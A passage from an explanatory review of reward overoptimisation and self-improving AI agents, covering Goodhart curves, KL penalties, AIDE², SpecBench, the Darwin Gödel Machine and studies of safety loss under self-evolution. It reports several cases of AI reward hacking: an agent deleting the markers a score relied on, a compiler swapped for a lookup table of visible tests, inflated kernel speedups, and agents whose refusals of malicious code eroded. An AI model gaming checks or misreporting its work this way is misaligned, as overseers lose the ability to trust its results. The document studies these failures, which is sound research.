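Under best-of-n selection, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Going from the peak to zero takes far more samples than reaching the peak, so best-of-n does its worst damage only when n is very large. Under reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

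Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxy models and more training data improved gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar result, so a given KL doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

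Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model.

### How much optimisation the data can support

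More data helped in 2022, but the experimenters found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons that people have made between answers, and K is the largest KL divergence that the developers allow, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The ceiling from K means that a model can't improve much if it stays close to its starting point. The ceiling from M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and, in the model of Aouad and colleagues, give no information about any others. Even a perfect optimiser can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

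So adding data brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M and raises the ceiling by about 41%. Doubling the ceiling would take a trillion comparisons. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since K should grow in step with ln M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one lets the optimiser exploit the proxy with no prospect of further real gains.

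To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. This is good evidence that the peak reward grows very slowly with M, but not for the exact formula, because plain ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the comparisons contained mistakes.

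The 2026 rule predicts the height of the peak but not the decline that follows, so it does not replace the 2022 curves. Its proof assumes that the quality of answers follows a bell curve. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train any model against the proxies.

### Which errors do harm

Overoptimisation is not inevitable. If a proxy scores every answer exactly 5 points too high, it ranks answers in the same order as the true reward, so optimising it still selects the best answer. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this case to show that the size of an error matters less than whether optimisation favours the answers it affects. He cites work on selection among sampled answers which found that, as selection gets stronger, true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

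Random noise does moderate harm. If true quality and the scorer's errors are independent and both follow bell curves, then on average the share of a high score that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When the variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points above. The score exaggerates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that this kind of error therefore can't explain the falling part of their curves.

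Rare, large errors can explain a fall in true performance, as the scorer with the buggy phrase showed. Performance can also fall when a proxy rewards something easy to produce and optimising for it reduces something the proxy doesn't measure. In other cases, the score rises while true performance stays the same. Wahi reports that a revision to a system's prompt raised the pass rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the automatic judge scored more highly, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

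Developers often try to limit such errors with a KL penalty, which subtracts β × KL from the score to discourage moving away from the starting model. (Developers choose this β, which is unrelated to the one in the curves.) The penalty works well against errors that follow a bell curve. A KL of 0.02 can raise their average by at most 0.2 standard deviations, by the inequality that Aouad and colleagues use to bound real gains.

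It can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the chance of an error above z is 1/z² for z ≥ 1. One answer in a trillion then has an error above a million, and those answers have an average error of two million. If the model now gives one of these answers once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 2,000. KL is only about 0.02, because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely these answers have become.

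β would have to be about 100,000 to stop this change from raising the penalised score. Even then, the model could raise it by choosing answers with still larger errors, so no fixed β is high enough. The policies with the best penalised scores can be barely better at the task than the starting model, because they behave as it did nearly all the time.

This calculation describes what the penalty allows, but an ordinary search would be unlikely to find a one-in-a-trillion answer. A score with a maximum also can't have a heavy tail, so capping the score is an easy way to protect against this failure. Capping doesn't help with requirements that the score leaves out.

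### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately built a proxy of that kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, each up to a cap, but not for correct answers.

During training, the proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a true reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and it stayed near zero. That sounds as if the training had been useless but harmless. The results on 320 new questions were much worse than that:

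| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The collapse did not show in the true reward because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero. The figures in the table give a true reward of about 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards.

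Sahoo and Shenk prove that a model can score just as well on this proxy without ever committing to an answer, provided that committing doesn't affect its style. The proxy therefore gives no incentive to answer, but this alone gives no incentive to avoid answering either. The set-up added one because responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, and the instructions put the answer last. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, and many probably ran out of room before they reached an answer. The model may therefore not have learned to avoid answering. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would settle this.

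The model may have kept its legal ability, since it was right on 65.7% of the questions it answered. But it answered only about 35, and on a smaller test set it got one out of five right. The experiment also used a single model and a single training run.

The harm started early. On 84 test questions, accuracy was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. The logged KL at step 45 was only about 0.007, so the KL penalty used in training (β = 0.02) was almost zero. This KL value may not be comparable with those on the 2022 curves, because training software often averages KL over tokens, while those curves use whole answers.

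One of Sahoo and Shenk's warning signs also failed. It was meant to measure how lawyerly a response looked regardless of its correctness, but it depended almost entirely on length, so it ended up near its maximum for nearly every response. A monitor that measures the same features the training rewards is of little use.

### Stopping early and penalising distance

If true reward rises and then falls, developers can avoid most of the fall by stopping near the peak. The timing doesn't have to be exact on the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, where any number of samples from 25 to 1,400 gives at least 93% of the maximum true reward. But the proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so developers need some independent measurement of the true objective to locate it. A held-out evaluation loses some of its independence each time they use it to decide when to stop.

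Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They think strong optimisation plausibly leads by default to a regime where the true objective falls as the proxy rises, and may fall without limit. They call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They are right that some gap between proxy and intention is unavoidable. But their case for expecting the worst rests on the lack of proof that the gap is harmless, which justifies caution but doesn't show how common harmful gaps are. The successful prediction from 1,000 to 60,000 samples shows that forecasting is sometimes possible, although it needed gold scores that a real developer wouldn't have. In the legal study, at least among the published checkpoints, there was no peak to find, and the best choice was not to optimise at all.

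KL penalties gave little benefit beyond early stopping in the 2022 experiments. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, which only made training converge sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this could depend on their training settings. Direct training on preferences tends to make answers longer, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting specifically for length did not reduce overoptimisation either, and might have made it worse.

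Changing what the score rewards addresses the cause more directly. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first, capping the reward for length at a point below the maximum response length, and adding a reward for correctness. On their proxy, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while long responses averaged about 1.0. The correctness reward would therefore have to be more than 2 points for a correct short answer to match the average long response.

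### Patching the rules after each exploit

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between a flawed reward and an environment with gaps that let the agent avoid the task. Developers can fix a flawed reward by changing what earns the agent points, and close gaps in the environment by fixing a bug or adding an explicit rule. The boundary is blurred, and a developer who catches an agent cheating, such as a coding agent that special-cases its tests, may not know which fix is needed.

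Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested the effect of adding a rule after every exploit. They built 72 simulated regulatory environments. Thirty-two used real regulations, without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. The other 40 contained planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in invented worlds. A language model read the rules and scoring criteria and proposed strategies, and a second model worked out the consequences. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever a strategy succeeded by exploiting one, the system added a patch against it to the rules. Later strategies that broke a patch earned nothing, and strategies that beat the best score so far earned extra.

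One environment rewarded travellers for reaching their destination cheaply. The model suggested buying a ticket for a longer journey and leaving at the stopover, with hand luggage only, because the airline would send checked bags on to the final stop. It also advised against linking frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. This single plan matched nine of the ten amendments the researchers had removed.

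Across the 32 historical environments, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25% of the missing amendments. Best-of-n sampling from the untrained model, with the same number of attempts, found 53.75%. So the model could already produce more than half of these loopholes before training, perhaps because it had read about them. In the environments with planted loopholes, reinforcement learning did no better than the best of the simpler methods. Training therefore gave a modest advantage on real regulations in this experiment, possibly because they have more loopholes left to find after the first ones close.

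Liu and colleagues then ran five of the historical environments for 100 rounds instead of 10. In most of them, the model reached its highest score early, so the patches limited what it could gain. But it kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many later strategies were the same exploit reworded to comply better with the patches, because the patches often banned a visible form of the exploit without blocking its mechanism.

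The theorem of Skalse and colleagues suggests why this can go on for so long. Banning particular policies does not make a proxy safe if the agent can still vary its behaviour continuously among the remaining policies. A patch can permanently fix an isolated bug, but if the score itself leaves something out, each ban only shifts the search to other policies.

Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, which delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. In three high-stakes environments, making the model's outputs less varied lowered the share of amendments it rediscovered from 70% to 57%, and a KL penalty made only a marginal difference. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged 37% of the loopholes.

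These results come from a simulation in which one language model decided what each strategy would achieve and whether it matched a historical loophole. Its matching decisions agreed with human judgement in 93 of 100 checked cases. Liu and colleagues did not test human expert review or monitoring after deployment, and they caution that their results don't rule out effective defences.

They also suggest that a regulator could run the search on a draft rule and close the gaps before anyone exploits them, with experts checking each supposed loophole. In the environment based on American drug patents, the first patch matched a reform that Congress passed in 2003, the next ones matched a Supreme Court ruling from 2013, and later ones resembled bills that have not yet become law. The reforms and bills are public, so the model may have drawn on discussion of them in its training data. A better test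 would use a new regulation that nobody has written about.

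## Experiments in which agents improve against a fixed score

Goodhart's law has little effect in board games. The rules determine who has won, and the designers of a chess program only want it to win, so the proxy score and the true objective are the same. Under these conditions, an agent can improve greatly through practice alone. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, reports that AlphaZero became stronger than rival programs in all three.

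According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero could still beat Stockfish because practice had taught it which positions were worth examining.

AlphaZero used the same architecture for chess, shogi and Go, which *Learning to Play* calls surprising. But each trained network could play only one game. The chess network takes chess positions as input and outputs chess moves. After a million more games it might be better at chess, but it still couldn't play Go, write a program or design a better network. People designed the learning procedure, and it didn't change as AlphaZero improved.

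### Agents that edit their own code

Programming is different because an agent's harness is a program, so an agent that gets better at programming might also get better at improving itself.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early attempt. Its "improver" is a program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, and uses a language model to produce better code. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve:

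I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, whose weights never change, and û measures how well an improver does on other tasks. Useful improvements became rarer when the model saw an English description of the scoring rule instead of its code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), an audit of the evidence for recursive self-improvement, reports that the improved version of the improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

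*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a whole coding agent. The system starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent analyzes the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

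An agent is more likely to become a parent if it scores well and has few working children. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen, so a feature that a greedy gate would discard for lowering the score can still contribute to a later improvement.

The system raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying language model stayed the same, but the system developed better editing tools and better ways of handling long inputs, among other things. Zhang and colleagues report that these features also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks.

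In one comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications. In another, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest version. Both did worse than the full system. The first result suggests that the edited agents had become better at editing agents, but it isn't conclusive, because that run and the full system's run soon had different agents to edit. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also modify itself better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite later work which found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants do.

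In a separate run, the researchers told the system to reduce hallucinated tool use, where an agent claims to have used a tool it never used. The score relied on markers to detect these false claims. One version of the agent removed the markers, which raised its score without solving the problem. This reward hacking was possible because the agent could edit the code that produced the markers.

### AIDE²: keeping the score out of the agent's sight

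Selecting agents by a score they never see can make such tricks harder. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called AIDE². They all work for Weco AI, which develops research agents and uses one in production, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

AIDE² consists of two nested loops:

```
repeat 99 times:
    an outer agent proposes a rewrite of the incumbent research agent
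    the rewritten agent works on a set of tasks, guided by visible scores,
        until it has spent its budget
    the system grades its chosen solutions on hidden data
    if the average grade is the highest so far, the rewrite
        becomes the new incumbent
```

The tasks include training machine learning models, solving optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improving the prompts and tools of other agents. Each task has a fixed dollar budget, so a research agent can't raise its grade by spending more. The research agent runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model changes during the run.

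The research agent sees only the visible scores, but the outer agent reads the hidden grades before it proposes the next rewrite. The rewrites could therefore still overfit to the tasks in the hidden evaluation.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the company's own research agent, which people had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the visible score, so a gate that used that score would have accepted them.

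### How much of the rise could be luck

A steady series of accepted changes is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop in which no proposal is any better than the starting agent and only noise separates their scores. The second version to receive a score has a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number of acceptances is

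1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

By luck alone, roughly one run in nine would have seven or more acceptances. Seven is slightly less likely than that because some of the 99 rewrites crashed and received no grade. The other two runs had two and four acceptances, which is within the range expected from luck.

Luck could also raise the grade. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of 100 equally good versions scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Luck alone could therefore produce a rise of 0.075 if the standard deviation were about 0.03. This calculation assumes that each version's error is independent, which is doubtful when all versions are tested on the same tasks. But it shows why the accepted changes needed a held-out evaluation.

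Srikanth and colleagues ran such an experiment on four outside benchmarks. Higher scores in the table are better, and the figure after ± is the standard error, which measures how much an average would vary by chance.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
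| Final agent | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses realistic research code. These resemble the tasks on which AIDE² selected its agents. WeatherBench 2 does not, since the agents there had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model.

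The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the run produced real improvements and not just lucky grades. Its advantage over the human-engineered agent is less consistent. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent did no better than the starting agent there. On MLE-Bench the lead is about the size of its standard error, and on FML-Bench it is even smaller.

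The weather result is the most interesting evidence about general capability, because the improved agents had never practised on anything similar. Both found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all three attempts, while the other two agents found a comparable solution at most once. But this was a single task, and the improved agents were still editing code to raise a measured score, as they had practised doing.

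Most of the benefit also came early. The agent from step 47 did slightly better than the final agent on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, and almost as well on FML-Bench. The last two accepted rewrites brought a clear further gain only on ALE-Bench.

### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always works on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have done well so far. Every five steps it also tries to improve the best solution with a different strategy. This helps when one strategy has stopped producing gains but starting again would discard a good solution.

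The other main change was to replace the full history of attempts, which the starting agent put into every prompt, with a short summary. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. When the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

These changes also helped when Srikanth and colleagues used the agents with other language models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, the final agent with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858, compared with 1,796 for the starting agent with Anthropic's much more expensive Fable 5. However, 48 runs of the starting agent at this budget ended early because their prompts became too long, so part of the gain came from fixing one serious fault. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made little difference to Fable 5.

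Some of the accepted code does nothing. For example, one rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks and found that it had never changed the agent's choice. A gate based only on the total grade cannot remove a useless part that arrives with a useful one.

Another rewrite affected the scoring on one task. The hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That seems fair, but the patch may also have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. The patch also shows that hiding an evaluation's results doesn't by itself stop an agent's code from affecting how the evaluation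 runs.

### Was the improved agent a better improver?

Srikanth and colleagues call their loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But the human-engineered agent proposed all 99 rewrites in the main run, and full recursion would require the improved agents to take over that job.

They tested this possibility separately in what they call an ignition test. In many growth models, gains level off. For gains to speed up instead, the improved agents have to be better at finding further improvements. The test used two outer agents: the improved agent from step 47 and the human-engineered agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps, and all six runs began by editing the same research agent.

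The runs with the improved agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those with the human-engineered agent at 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the human-engineered agent after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because three runs per agent are too few, and they say more runs would be too expensive.

Both averages are close to the 0.778 that the main run reached, which may be near the limit of what a better harness can achieve on these tasks with Gemini 3 Flash. If so, a better improver could reach that limit faster but couldn't get a much higher final grade. The difference between 20 and 40 steps is worth following up, ideally with harder tasks that leave more room for improvement.

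### Less hacking on short tasks

AIDE² selected agents by their scores, so it might have favoured agents that were good at inflating their scores. To check, Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up GPU kernels, a type of task not used in the selection. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained.

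A result counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself but then crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the starting agent had 21 such cases (55%), the agent from step 47 had 15 (39%) and the final agent had 12 (32%). The human-engineered agent had 15.

The difference between 12 and 15 could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is more convincing. But the rate covers all 38 combinations, including those with no apparent speedup, so an agent that found fewer speedups of any kind would also have a lower rate.

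Srikanth and colleagues say that the loop never explicitly optimised for less hacking and that they don't know which rewrites reduced it. But the hidden grade indirectly favoured honest solutions, because a trick that raises only the visible score doesn't improve the grade and uses up budget that the agent could have spent on something better. The final agent's prompts also tell the model that hidden data will determine its score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. That instruction could have carried over directly to the kernels.

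### More hacking on long tasks

An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026), had a less encouraging result. It asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software from scratch, ranging from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. Each task has visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that check whether the same features work together, as the written specification requires. In a database task, for example, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test checks a single query that does both.

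Every model that Zhao and colleagues tested passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with program length. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs of less than 10,000 lines and 100 points for those of more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since some short programs are hard to get right and some long ones divide easily into parts. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

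In the most striking case, an agent wrote a real C compiler during one run but later replaced it with a 2,900-line table. The table recognised the visible test programs and returned the answers the agent had looked up for them.

| Version | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |

The search chose the lookup table because it selected by visible score, as designed. A search that used the hidden score would have kept the real compiler.

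Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary failure, because an agent that tried to connect the features and failed would get the same result.

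When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. A different C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, still had a gap of 14.5 points. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, because its developers had tested it only on valid programs.

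### Why the two results may be compatible

Selection made agents hack less in AIDE², while longer searches in SpecBench often left the gap as large as before or widened it. The difference probably comes mainly from the score used for selection. SpecBench's searches used the visible score, on which a good lookup table can do as well as a real compiler. AIDE² selected whole agents by their hidden results over many tasks, so an agent that often accepted such tricks would tend to be replaced.

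The length of the search may matter too. In AIDE²'s kernel test, each agent had only 20 steps. An earlier study, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, gave agents 100 steps on 43 kernel tasks. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100, perhaps because agents find most of the real improvements early. So AIDE²'s final agent might hack less than its ancestor at 20 steps and still hack a great deal at 100.

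The same study gives reason to doubt that a warning in the prompt would be enough. Some agents had to review their work for signs of reward hacking when the visible score improved. This lowered the hacking rate on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%, but the rate on algorithm problems rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

A direct test would be to run AIDE²'s starting and final agents on SpecBench's tasks, or on the kernel tasks with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. If the final agent's advantage lasted, selection on hidden scores would have produced a more general resistance to hacking. If the advantage disappeared as the search got longer, the rewrites would only have delayed the hacking.

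Even in the better result, the hacking rate is 32%. The experiments also provide little evidence about other aspects of safety, such as whether an agent still refuses harmful requests after several generations of changes.

### Research without a score to raise

Every agent described so far had a score to improve, but much of research consists of deciding what to measure and judging whether the answer is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that kind of work.

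In one experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, additional computing power and the open web to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

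The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions similar to those of the original authors. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and presented the weak negative results as real findings.

More time or money wouldn't obviously have helped, since both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times but never received an acceptance. These reviewers raised many of the objections human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that.

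When AIDE²'s final agent gets stuck, it tries a new strategy on its best solution. But it needs a score to identify that solution. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had only written criticism, and they didn't turn it into a better plan.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. However, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

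The study shows that success on measured tasks doesn't establish that an agent can do the rest of AI research. This matters for the prospect of compounding gains, because an agent that can only raise a given score still needs people to choose the score. None of the study's agents came from a self-improvement loop, so it leaves open whether such a loop could produce a better researcher.

### How often researchers test for recursion

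Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of systems that improve themselves, using papers available by October 2026. Of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used in any selection, and 22% reported independent tests of at least two full runs of the loop.

Twenty-six of the 90 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four compared the old and new improvers using the same starting system and budget.

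This comparison is needed even when gains grow from round to round. Suppose a system is hard to improve at first, so that any improver would add 0.1 to its score. Later it reaches a state where any improver would add 0.8. The gains have grown eightfold, but the improver is no better. Conversely, a system close to the maximum score may improve more and more slowly even though its improver is getting better.

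The later improver did better in three of the four matched comparisons, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results. In the MetaRSI comparison, the original improver raised the score of one copy of the starting system by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the score of an identical copy by 7.2. In the MASS comparison, scores given by AI judges rose, while scores on two benchmarks with automatic tests stayed flat.

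The audit also collected 24 studies in which gains during development carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding system, raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks that guided its evolution, but gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two separate benchmarks. In a robotics study, the loop kept accepting skills that passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. One evaluator checked whether the robot came within a certain distance of an object, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

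An AI assistant did most of the audit's coding of the studies, and it made far more errors than a human coder on a random sample of 30. After correction, 45% of the sampled studies that call themselves recursive used properly separate tasks, compared with 60% overall, and 14% tested repeated runs, compared with 22% overall. The search also covered only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it.

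An improver may have gotten better even if the researchers didn't test for it. A successful comparison of two improvers shows only one step of improvement. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several generations and find that each new improver's advantage keeps growing.

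## Experiments on whether safety survives successive generations

AIDE²'s final agent cheated less often than its ancestor, but AIDE²'s hidden grades gave no credit for tricks that raised only the visible score. Most benchmarks don't measure whether an agent refuses to write malware or asks permission before changing someone's files. A loop that selects for performance could damage such habits, because versions without them score higher if the habits take extra time or money. Even if they don't, a later edit can break them by accident, and the gate won't detect it.

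*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives the example of a coding agent that finds a fix that bypasses a permission. If the agent forgets the fix, the harm ends with the task, but if it stores the fix as a skill and scores well, it will reuse it in later tasks, and a model trained on those tasks may learn it too. An evaluator that counts finished tasks but overlooks permission violations will keep favouring the fix.

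### Changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for losses of this kind in existing self-improving systems. It tested changes to the model's weights, memory and tools, and to the workflow that combines several model calls.

Among methods that update a model's weights, they mainly studied Absolute-Zero, in which one model invents coding problems and trains itself to solve them. Every model they tested was less safe after this training, although the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. They also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, measuring safety every 10 steps, and found that it declined gradually. They saw a similar loss in SEAgent, an agent that trains itself to operate a computer. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it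 had previously avoided. These before-and-after comparisons don't show whether self-training is worse for safety than the same amount of ordinary training.

Shao and colleagues tested how accumulated memory affects safety when the model's weights don't change. They used SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws strategies from its past attempts and adds them to its prompt. After SE-Agent had spent three rounds on 50 software problems using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, they gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the accumulated strategies. The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. Some of that drop may come from having any long text about programming in the prompt, rather than from what the agent had learned.

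Memory can also make an agent less safe suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely for about 60 rounds and then became much less safe. According to its logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. This reward hacking arose in ordinary use, without any training.

To test tools, Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks a harmless archive, and may write a tool for this. It then unpacks a second archive, which might contain a file path designed to overwrite part of the system. Across eight language models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of these, the tool itself was insecure. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check when using it. The 65.5% figure alone doesn't show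 that reusing tools caused the harm, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways of combining model calls. It started with a workflow in which a model generates one answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation on programming exercises, the workflow had the model generate three answers, then combine them or choose one. The share of malicious code requests that the model refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

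Choosing among three responses could explain much of this fall. If each response has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the final step always prefers a non-refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three responses are refusals, which happens 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. Three responses from one model to the same request are unlikely to be independent, so this can't be the whole explanation. But a step that improves performance can weaken refusals in this way without any change to the model.

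Simple fixes helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's final step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

### Comparing an agent with a twin that does not evolve

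In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that average differences of this kind don't show whether a particular failure came from the agent's changes or from chance. Two runs of the same agent can differ a great deal, so the team paired each self-evolving agent with a copy that never changes.

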